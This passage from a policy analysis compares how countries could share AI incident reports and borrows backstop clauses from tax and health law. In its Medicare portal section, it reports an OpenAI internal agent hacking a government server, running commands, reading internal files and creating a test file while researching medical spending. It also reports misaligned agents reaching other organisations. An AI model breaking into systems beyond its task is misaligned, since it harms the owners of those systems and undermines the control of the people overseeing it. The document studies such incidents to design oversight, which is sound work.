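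The case for reporting before anyone is hurt is strongest when harm would be severe and hard to reverse. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions for such early reporting: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Theft of a model's weights can meet all three. The developer sees the theft but not what the thieves do with the model elsewhere. Public health has a precedent in the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

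*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no national security threat. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur break into a hospital network, a single break-in with the model's help would be reportable even if the hospital stopped the intrusion. This trigger fits each system closely, but a cautious case with few claims would produce few reports. The proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for systems they use internally.

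No rule in the study by Schwab and colleagues creates a binding duty to report near misses. The European Code of Practice defines them, but the AI Office learns of one mainly when the developer updates its safety documents. The developer does so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Under South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial companies, concern that a serious incident may occur is enough to call for a report.

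### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in each of their twenty jurisdictions. They accepted only primary texts, and outside experts checked the findings. They counted a provision only if it concerned notification of harm that met the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which includes death, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence", which distinguishes a country that has no rule from one that nobody has examined.

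The result was 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences. These figures count database records, not countries, and some of the 27 provisions only recommend reporting. Eight jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of any kind: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none in their domestic law, but EU law applies there directly.

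Only nine provisions address companies that provide AI models or systems. Three are binding and in force, and all three are European, so no provider outside the EU has a binding duty in force. Of the other six, two are EU guidance, two are the requests for procedures without a trigger, and two belong to a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years.

The sample did not include the United States or China, so this finding does not describe the whole world and does not conflict with California's binding duty.

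The European and non-European duties also differ in completeness. Six provisions set a definite period, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set a definite period and state a consequence. Two of these are European, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives public bodies in the judiciary 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI. It has all four elements, but it would not help D, because it requires one part of the state to report to another and does not bind developers.

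The study shows what the texts require but doesn't show whether anyone complies. It probably favours the EU somewhat, since its categories draw partly on the EU AI Act, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. It may already be out of date for South Korea, which was consulting on a draft notice that might add a duty for operators of high-performance AI.

### Duties borrowed from other laws

Some governments have no reporting channel specifically for AI, so they use an existing one from another field. Schwab and colleagues found eight such provisions, drawn from rules on financial crime, cyber incidents, data and health breaches, and online safety. This is practical because the regulator already has power over the companies, and company staff know where to send a report. Mature financial rules can also require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, which no AI rule in the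 study does.

But a borrowed reporting channel usually keeps its old trigger. Suppose the agent in D recommends the wrong dose of a drug instead of locking people out. No personal data leaks, so the data-protection rule doesn't apply. The records system keeps running and nobody has attacked it, so there is no outage or attack to report. Patients are harmed, but neither the data-protection regulator nor the cyber regulator is entitled to a report, even though both have working channels.

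A second limitation appears in South Korea, where the AI Basic Act sets duties for developers above a compute threshold but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision the study found there is in guidance that says financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system. The guidance sets no penalty and does not cover other organizations, such as hospitals.

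A government can keep an existing reporting channel and change what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report if suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, and officials can then find the AI cases among the other reports. India's six-hour rule similarly covers AI-assisted exploitation explicitly, but it is better suited to crimes committed with AI than to cases such as the failure of a hospital's own AI agent. D would need to add a trigger for the failure itself, such as an AI system contributing to a serious injury, and a form field that identifies the model.

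### When an incident needs an international response

Gomez and colleagues propose a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident reported to one authority requires other countries to act. An incident leads to escalation if countries need to coordinate a response, or to an alert if they should share information or offer help. Otherwise it needs no international response.

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
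|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, no international response |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, no international response |
| 3. Immediate danger | Did the model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
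| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate when criterion 6 also applies |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | If so, escalate severe cases and consider an alert for others |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | A separate factor in favour of escalation |
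| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries? | If so, issue an alert |

The hospital in D clearly meets the first two criteria, because an AI agent caused the lockout and the setting is civilian. The third is doubtful, because the hospital lost control of the agent but the developer may not have lost control of the model. The fourth depends on information that D may lack. If hospitals in two other countries had the same failure within the set period, assessors would combine the three accidents and rate the total harm. They would then ask whether D could contain the problem alone. D could disconnect its own hospitals, but only the developer in A could correct the model for everyone. The incident would therefore qualify for escalation if assessors rated the harm severe, and for an alert if they rated it lower.

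Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no response. A state-sponsored hacking campaign that used an AI coding tool qualified immediately. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not qualify, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The criteria also excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In that case, the company's system might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

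Cumulative harm caused the most difficulty. Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image would score below the severe level, so the case qualified only because the fourth criterion combined them. Even then, the harm did not meet the scale's description of severe in any single category, and neither did psychological harm from chatbots. Both cases were therefore escalated on the assessors' judgement of the total harm. Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

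The pattern criterion is still the most useful addition for a country in D's position. Every duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and none creates a body to combine reports across developers. Combined reports would still miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado note that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered only through national intelligence and journalism.

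### Report overload and candour

If companies must report only incidents that cause injury, the authority will miss warnings, but requiring them to report every warning can overwhelm it. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies already have this second problem internally, with large numbers of automated alerts forcing staff to spend time separating real incidents from false alarms. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) include how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

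Continuous harms are the extreme case. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting every case would mean a constant stream of reports, but with no reports the authority would learn nothing about a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers instead report abnormal changes, much as banks monitor fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would have to agree on what to measure, which they have not yet done.

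Arnold and Llerena would require reports on a wider range of single events but keep the first report short. A company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice and provide the details later or when officials ask. It could cover less urgent events in periodic reports.

Suppose a developer has 300 events a year that might reveal a safety failure, and a full report takes 40 hours. Full reports on all of them would take 12,000 hours. If the developer instead files a one-hour notice for each event and officials request full reports on ten, the total falls to 700 hours. This approach depends on officials choosing the right ten, so each notice has to name the model, the kind of failure and the countries affected. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, which often wouldn't give officials enough information to choose.

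Penalties can also discourage reporting, because a company that expects a fine for what it reveals has a reason to reveal less. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest that a government pursuing both may need separate systems. India's AI guidelines take this approach, proposing a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty.

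A drafter can ease the conflict by penalising developers for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself. A developer would then be fined for hiding the hospital accident but not for reporting it on time. The developer would still fear lawsuits and other regulators, especially if A sends the report to D, where prosecutors might use it as evidence. A could promise that recipients will use the report only to prevent further harm, but that promise would offer little protection unless it is also binding under D's law.

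Regulators depend less on a developer's candour when other people can also report incidents. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, as O'Melveny explains. In aviation, where reports come from several sources, American reporting systems captured an estimated 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent.

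Anonymous or combined reports also encourage candour, and Arnold and Llerena would allow both. They are useful for studying common failures but are a poor basis for a backstop. To decide whether to demand another report, D needs to know whether a particular developer has reported a particular accident, and it cannot tell from a report that omits either detail.

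## Choosing which country receives the first report

A primary rule has to name one authority to receive the first report, but the countries involved can obtain different facts and act on them in different ways.

### The four candidates

The first report could go to the developer's home country, the country that hosts the hardware, the country where the developer sells the model, or the country where harm occurs. In the A to D case, D is both the place of sale and the place of harm, but the two can differ, such as when an agent breaks into a computer in a country where its developer has no customers.

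| First recipient | Access to evidence | Power over the developer | Speed | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home country | Plans, logs and staff, but little about harm abroad | Strongest | Early for training runs, slower for harm abroad | Hard: the developer would have to move its parent company |
| Country hosting the hardware | Location, capacity and use of the chips | Strong over the cluster owner, weak over a foreign developer | Early for training runs | Easy: the developer can rent chips elsewhere |
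| Country of sale | The released model and its users | Depends on the size of the market | Usually too late for training runs | Moderate: the developer can withhold the model |
| Country of harm | Victims and damaged systems | Weak, unless the developer also does business there | Fast if someone notices the harm | Hard: the developer doesn't choose the place |

Country A's officials can visit the developer's offices, question its engineers and order it to preserve its logs. Officials elsewhere have to ask for A's help or threaten the developer's business in their own countries.

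Renting chips in another country is much easier than moving a company. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, compute providers and their customers may shift to places with lighter rules, since large providers already have data centres in many countries and customers can use them remotely. Some governments might encourage this, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. However, only the country where a data centre is located can send an inspector to count its chips.

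A country of sale can exclude the developer from its market. The EU can use this power against developers anywhere because few of them would give up their European customers. A country that provides one percent of a developer's revenue has much less influence. A rule based on sales may also fail to cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

The country where an AI incident causes harm can use access to its market to put some pressure on developers to report it. Australia's government intends its planned duty to notify incidents to cover all frontier AI companies that wish to operate there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with no business in Australia could still ignore the duty.

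### Why compute and incident reports may need different recipients

For a compute report, the home country, A, is usually the best first recipient. Before a training run, no product exists and no one has been harmed, so D has no evidence of its own and nothing urgent to do. A rule based on hardware would involve both B and C, and a third authority if the developer added a site in another country. A can receive one total for all the sites and question the people who planned the run. With thirty days' notice, it also has time to pass the report to B and C, even if that takes a few days.

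After an incident, the country of harm often makes the urgent decisions. D may be able to warn its other hospitals within hours, while A's power over the developer matters later, when investigators need logs.

Some incidents have not yet caused harm in any country. If thieves copy a model's weights, nobody knows where the harm will occur, so the developer's home country is the only practical first recipient. An incident rule could therefore require developers to report first to the country of harm if they can identify one, and to their home country otherwise.

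### Reporting through an allied government

Heim and colleagues propose a form of equivalence for the United States and its allies. A compute provider would report a foreign customer to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information under an agreement.

If B were the United States and A an ally, A could compare the cluster owner's report with what the developer had already told it. If the customer came from a country without an agreement, the owner would still report to the American government. This gives other countries a reason to join, because they would then be the first to receive reports on their own companies.

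The paper covers the proposal in only three sentences and calls for more research on the subject, so a drafter would have to work out most of the conditions.

The two countries' reports must have comparable content. In the earlier example of a run on two clusters, the developer rented 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations of capacity in B but performed only 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> training operations there. Suppose B requires a report when rented capacity exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while A requires one when training compute at a site exceeds 10<sup>26</sup>. If B accepts compliance with A's rule, the owner files nothing in either country. The agreement should therefore specify the threshold, the quantity it applies to, and the details a report must include about the customer, its parent company, the chips and the dates.

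Onward sharing must be at least partly automatic, because B can't request a report it doesn't know exists. A could send B a short notice of every filing within a fixed number of days, and B could then ask for the full report. The backstop rule covers what B may do if A stops sharing.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange because the proposal only partly avoids the privacy problem that prompted it. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy adequately. If A were in the EU and forwarded whole files to B, the same objection could arise. Most of a compute report is about companies, but the names of a customer's owners are personal data. A could withhold those names until B explained why it needed them.

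Technology may eventually reduce how much information needs protection. Some data-centre chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as whether it ran a particular safety test, without revealing its code or data. This technique is called confidential computing, and its developers have not yet fully tested it for this purpose.

The agreement must also limit what governments do with the reports. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services on request, and in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A customer could reasonably fear that a safety report would reach an intelligence agency. The agreement could list the permitted uses of a report, name the offices that may read it, and require A's consent before B passes it to a third country.

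A developer could still exploit the rule by signing its cloud contract through a subsidiary in whichever allied country applies the least scrutiny. Basing the rule on the home country of the ultimate parent company would prevent this. Heim and colleagues also warn that a cluster owner and a developer in the same group have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, which weakens the arrangement. In that case, B should probably keep its own report, because its inspectors can check the hardware.

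### The Medicare portal breach

The June 2026 breach in Australia shows how much it can matter who receives an incident report. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age, whose timeline draws on documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare.

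The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
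|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
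| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Press accounts such as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* date the breach to 18 June and put the delay at 84 days. That count runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using the same country's dates for both gives a delay of 83 days.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform those affected even when it had only partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian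 inquiry* reports.

No law appears to have required OpenAI to report the incident to anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Australia's national AI plan of December 2025 had relied on existing laws and dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* explains.

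SB 53, the law in OpenAI's home state of California, probably did not cover the breach. Even if it had, California officials would have had no duty to inform Australia. The European duty probably did not apply either, because the breach caused none of the serious harms that European law lists.

It is unclear whether the breach was a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles other outlets' reports, says that the agent broke no current law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked about this, and that the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. Even if a court found that the breach was a crime, OpenAI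 would not necessarily have had a duty to report it.

A reporting duty on the victim would have failed too, because Services Australia didn't know about the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had not detected it, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. A hospital notices when an agent locks out its staff, but after a quiet intrusion the country of harm may hold evidence that nobody has examined. A rule that sends the first report to the country of harm must therefore bind the developer.

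### Which recipient would have informed Australia soonest

The next table shows when Australia would have learned of the breach under different hypothetical rules. In each case, the reporting period starts on 12 August, and the developer and the home authority both use all the time they have.

| First recipient | Developer has 3 days | Developer has 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, as the country of harm | 15 August | 27 August |
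| United States, as the home country, which shares within 7 days | 22 August | 3 September |
| United States, as the home country, which shares within 30 days | 14 September | 26 September |

Direct notice is the fastest under either deadline. With a three-day deadline, it would have reached Australia 26 days before OpenAI's email did. But the deadline can matter more than which country receives the first report. A report made to the United States in three days, then passed on to Australia a week later, would have arrived sooner than a direct report made in fifteen days. If the United States had taken thirty days to share the report, Australia would have learned of the breach later than it actually did.

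Australia could also have received the report as a country of sale, with the same dates as in the first row, but only if the rule covered internal models. A rule that relied on the country hosting the hardware would have helped little, because the cluster owner could have seen that OpenAI was using its chips but would have had no reason to know that an agent running on them had entered a portal in Australia. Even if OpenAI itself had filed in the host country, that country would have had to pass the report on.

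None of these rules would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. Finding it sooner would have required better monitoring, or a reporting period that starts when a developer should have known of the incident.

The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, where its email waited almost 36 hours, and another four days passed before the Australian Signals Directorate heard of it. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said reports must be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's was not. Australia could solve part of this problem itself by publishing one address for such notices and staffing it around the clock.

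### One filing or a direct notice

The best argument for a single filing is that one developer's agents can affect many countries. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. If those organisations were in 25 countries, each with its own form and deadline, the staff trying to stop the agents would spend much of their time on paperwork. A single authority could also see a pattern that no affected country would notice alone. Services Australia rated its own incident as low in impact, which was reasonable for one statistics portal but would have been misleading if applied to the whole series.

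Sending every report to one authority also means fewer governments hold details of unfixed flaws. The home authority can share the details of each flaw with only the country that needs to fix it.

Direct notice is better when the danger is ongoing. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident, and another intruder could have used the same flaw. According to HeadTopics, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, a week is too long to wait for another government to forward the report. Only Australia could take the portal offline, and it did so the day its staff confirmed the flaw.

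A single filing also makes the country of harm depend on the home country's goodwill. A's government may want to protect an important company, or may give minor harm abroad low priority. Direct notice is therefore the better first step when an incident affects an identifiable system in another country. The advantages of a single filing apply mostly to the full report, which takes longer to write and is less urgent.

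### Dividing the notice from the full report

A rule can use both methods by assigning each report to a different authority. The developer would send the country of harm a short notice within three days of learning of an incident. The notice would identify the affected system, state when the incident happened, including the time zone, describe what the agent did, explain how to close the flaw, and name someone to call. The home authority would receive a copy and a list of any other countries the developer had notified.

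Within thirty days, the developer would file the full report only with the home authority. This technical account would include the model's identity, the safeguards in use, the relevant logs, the cause and the corrections. The home authority would check it and forward the relevant parts to each affected country within a week. A shared reference number would connect the two documents, and the country of harm would send its questions through the home authority rather than demand a second full report.

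In the Medicare case, Australia would have received the notice by 15 August and could have closed the portal about a month earlier. The full report would have been due in the United States on 11 September and in Australia a week later. OpenAI's actual email was close to a usable short notice. It described the method, the files the agent had reached and the test file, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email was long enough, but it needed to arrive sooner and at the right address.

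Early notices will contain mistakes. When Australia announced the breach, Albanese named three other government bodies whose websites the agent might have interacted with. His deputy, Richard Marles, said those interactions appeared normal and involved only public information. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Developers should be able to correct a notice without penalty, because otherwise they will delay reporting until they are sure.

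The two governments and the developer also need a rule on publication. On 18 September, officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Secrecy was reasonable while the flaw was open, but the portal had already been offline for three days. A rule could delay publication until the affected organisation fixes the flaw or a set period passes, so that neither side can keep an embarrassing incident secret indefinitely.

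The same division works for compute reports, although the full report comes first. The developer would send A its complete estimate before the run, and send B and C a short notice with the reference number and the capacity it planned to use in their territory. B and C could then compare the notice with the cluster owner's records without holding the developer's plans.

Australia has not yet settled these questions for its own law. On the day ministers released the review's recommendations, they announced plans for a duty to report incidents quickly, which a new regulator would enforce. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement gave no thresholds or start date and did not address limits on how officials may use the reports.

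Those limits matter because the review makes two recommendations that could conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) explains that the review asks the government to explore protections, modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. The review also suggests considering a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A prompt notice to Australia could be the first evidence in such a prosecution, and any protection would also have to bind the country that receives the full report.

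## Writing the conditions that activate and switch off a backstop

Once a rule names A as the first recipient, B, C and D need to know what counts as a failure by A. The developer needs to know when such a failure requires it to file elsewhere, and when that extra duty ends. International tax law already has clauses for this, and the most useful ones cover filing reports rather than paying tax.

### Country-by-country tax reports

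A multinational group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million has to report its revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in each country where it operates. Tax officials use this country-by-country report to look for groups that may be shifting profits to low-tax countries. The standard text is the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015), which contains a model law and model agreements for exchanging the reports. Many countries outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also apply this standard.

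Under the model law, the group's ultimate parent company files one report with the tax authority of its home country within 12 months of the end of the financial year. That authority automatically sends the report to the other countries where the group operates, provided it has exchange agreements with them, normally within 15 months of the end of the year. Subsidiaries abroad only tell their local authority which company will file the report and where, so that local officials know whom to ask if it never arrives. The suggested date for this notice in the model text is a full year before the report is due.

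Another country may make a local subsidiary file the report in three cases:

- The parent has no duty to file at home.
- The two countries have a treaty that permits them to exchange tax information, but no agreement to exchange these reports is in effect by the filing deadline.
- The home country is in "systemic failure", and the local authority has notified the subsidiary.

Systemic failure means that the home country has an exchange agreement in effect but has either suspended exchange for reasons the agreement doesn't allow or persistently failed to send reports in its possession. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) explains that a suspension under the agreement's terms doesn't count. An authority may suspend exchange with a partner that has misused the reports, and the partner cannot then call this a systemic failure and collect the same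 reports from local subsidiaries. An AI agreement needs the same exclusion. Without it, B could pass developers' reports to its intelligence service, lose access to A's copies as a result, and recover the information through its backstop.

A group can avoid local filing even when one of the three cases applies by appointing one subsidiary as a "surrogate parent", which files in its own country for the whole group. This removes the duty to file in a third country if the surrogate's country requires such reports and has an exchange agreement with the third country, and if the group has told both countries' authorities about the arrangement. The surrogate's country must also not be in systemic failure, but the model law words this condition badly. Taken literally, it ends the exemption only if the surrogate's own country announces the failure, which a failing authority is unlikely to do. A drafter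 who borrows the clause should instead end the exemption when the country that is not receiving the reports declares the failure.

The model exchange agreement deals separately with a single company's default. If an authority suspects that a foreign group has filed a wrong report or none, it tells the group's home authority, which must use the measures available under its own law, and the local subsidiary takes on no new duty.

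These clauses fill gaps in a mostly complete network for exchanging tax reports. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025) lists over 120 jurisdictions with filing laws and more than 4,900 bilateral exchange relationships. AI authorities have no comparable network, so a backstop with the same conditions would at first be active almost everywhere.

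The treaty requirement has drawn the sharpest criticism. If a poor country has no tax treaty with the parent's country, it receives no report from there, and it can't require a local one while the parent must file at home. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues that the OECD designed the framework to limit access to reports, including for developing countries' authorities. It advises these authorities to require local filing whenever a report fails to arrive, whatever the reason. The OECD's motive is debatable, but the wording does restrict access. The same wording would be worse in an AI law, because countries have no general treaties on exchanging AI reports, so the condition could almost never be met. An AI clause should therefore apply whenever no sharing agreement is in effect, with or without a treaty.

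Viet Nam has a lighter variant. According to the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*, it doesn't apply the standard local filing rule. Instead, if the parent must file a report at home, the Vietnamese subsidiary obtains a copy and must provide it on request. Officials receive only the reports they ask for, but the method provides nothing when the home country requires no report.

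### The minimum tax and the health regulations

Under the global minimum tax, large groups should pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country. The tax puts countries in a different order, which the OECD's *FAQs on model GloBE rules* (2025) sets out. The country where the profits arise may collect the missing tax first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent's country collects it. If that country has no such rule, a parent company lower in the ownership chain pays the tax in its own country. Last, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect what remains, for example by refusing tax deductions. Groups headquartered in the United States can claim an exemption from this rule.

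A country-by-country report goes first to the parent company's country, while the country where the profit is earned has the first right to collect the minimum tax. Similarly, under the AI rules in the previous section, compute reports go to the developer's home country and urgent incident notices go to the country where the harm occurred.

A formula largely determines when the tax backstop, the undertaxed profits rule, switches off. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), the backstop collects nothing on a low-taxed subsidiary if the parent companies that hold the group's whole interest in it must apply a recognised rule at home. Otherwise, the backstop amount falls by whatever a recognised rule has already charged. Governments review one another's laws to decide which rules to recognise, and they can recognise a rule temporarily before the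 full review is complete.

The minimum tax has its own information return, with the reverse of the default for country-by-country reports. Every local company must file the return unless the parent, or another company the group has chosen, has filed it in a country that has an exchange agreement with the local company's country. Officials therefore don't have to discover a failure before they can demand the return. For AI, this default would be safer wherever a missing report is hard to notice, but a developer active in forty countries would have to check forty sets of agreements before each filing.

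Participating governments have also agreed in advance to the order in which the tax rules apply. Even a country that never adopts the minimum tax agrees that others may apply it to companies operating on its territory, and the OECD (2026) repeats this commitment in a package on how the rules fit together. Country A has not consented to an AI backstop, and may treat country B's demand as interference with one of its own companies.

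The International Health Regulations set much shorter deadlines. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international health emergency. WHO must ask the country concerned to verify a report from another source before acting on it. The country then has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide the information it has, according to the amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Other countries must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller arriving from the affected country.

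If the country refuses WHO's offer to work with it, WHO should share what it knows with other governments if the risk is large enough to justify it. Before the amendments, the text said only that WHO "may" do so. If WHO's director-general and the country haven't agreed within 48 hours on whether the event is an international emergency, the question goes through a procedure involving an expert committee. The amended text applies to 182 of the 196 countries bound by the regulations, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page.

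This procedure does not require a hospital or company to file with a second authority. WHO stops depending on one source, and D could do the same by collecting reports from its own hospitals.

AI rules can borrow the tax system's conditions, but not its long deadlines or yearly schedule. Last year's profits don't change, so a tax report that arrives fifteen months later still helps officials choose which groups to examine. A compute report that late would probably describe a model already on sale, and a warning about an agent inside a hospital network may be useless after a day. Officials also notice a missing tax report because every large group owes one every year, whereas training runs and accidents have no fixed date.

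The activation condition must therefore depend on something the backstop authority can observe. B can check whether A has a reporting law, whether an agreement is in effect and whether a copy has arrived, but not whether A has received every report it should have. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point about escalation criteria, which cannot work if they require data that nobody holds.

### Objective tests and declared failures

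An objective condition depends on a fact that the developer can look up, such as whether the primary country has a reporting law. A discretionary condition requires a judgement, for instance that the primary country "does not effectively enforce" its law. Objective conditions are predictable and hard to abuse, but the primary country can defeat them by passing a law and ignoring it. A discretionary condition can still activate the backstop in that case, but developers can't easily predict when it will, and the backstop country can use it to make demands for political reasons.

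The OECD's model law combines the two. The missing duty and the missing agreement are matters of record, and systemic failure requires a finding. An AI clause for B could follow the same pattern:

> A developer must file its compute report with B's authority by the backstop deadline if any of the following is true on that date: (a) A's law does not require the report, (b) no agreement requires A to share the report with B, or (c) B has declared A to be in systemic failure and the declaration is in effect.

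The definition of systemic failure needs to be wider than in tax. The OECD's tax definition covers reports that the home country has but doesn't send. If A never makes its developers file, it has no reports to send and arguably doesn't fail under that definition. B's definition should therefore cover a persistent failure to collect reports as well as a failure to share them, although a failure to collect is harder to prove.

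A backstop with a lower threshold than the primary rule can become the primary rule for runs between the two thresholds. If A requires reports above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and B's backstop starts at 10<sup>25</sup>, a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> creates no duty in A, so the developer has to file in B. International Tax Review's *Top 20 questions and answers on new GloBE Model Rules Commentary* describes the same problem with the undertaxed profits rule, where a lower revenue threshold would make the backstop the primary rule for some groups. The OECD guidance prevents this for country-by-country reports by prohibiting local filing if the home country's exemption is consistent with the agreed standard.

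AI has no agreed standard, so nobody can say whether A's higher threshold is a loophole or a reasonable choice. If B mainly wants A's reports, it should use A's threshold. If B wants reports on smaller runs, it would do better to openly write a primary rule for them than to call that rule a backstop.

Countries also need a rule for the period when A has passed a law that hasn't taken effect. The OECD faced this in 2016 and let parent companies in such countries file at home voluntarily. A voluntary report removed the duty to file locally in other countries if the home country's law was in place by the filing deadline and the exchange agreement was in effect. The law didn't have to cover that year yet. A voluntary filing in A could switch off the backstops in B and C in the same way. Exchange can take years to start. In one example in the guidance, a country that ratifies the tax convention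 in September 2019 receives its first reports in March 2023 at the earliest, unless it declares that the convention applies to earlier periods.

### Who declares a failure, and how long A has to fix it

A won't declare its own failure, and B has an interest in declaring it. The tax agreement lets the authority that is missing the reports decide, but it must consult the other authority first. Once it declares a failure, the OECD's secretariat informs the failing authority and then all the other participants. Either authority may bring in others to help find a solution.

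A systemic failure exists only between the two countries concerned. If A sends reports to C but not to B, only B can declare one. This is sensible because a shared declaration would expose the developer to demands from countries that already have its report.

The alternative is a joint review, as in the minimum tax, where governments decide together whose law qualifies. This is fairer to A, but it takes longer and allows A's allies to protect it. For AI reports, B should probably decide by itself and publish its reasons, and A should have the right to request a joint review afterwards. AI authorities have no secretariat, so their agreement would also have to assign one of them to keep a public list of declarations.

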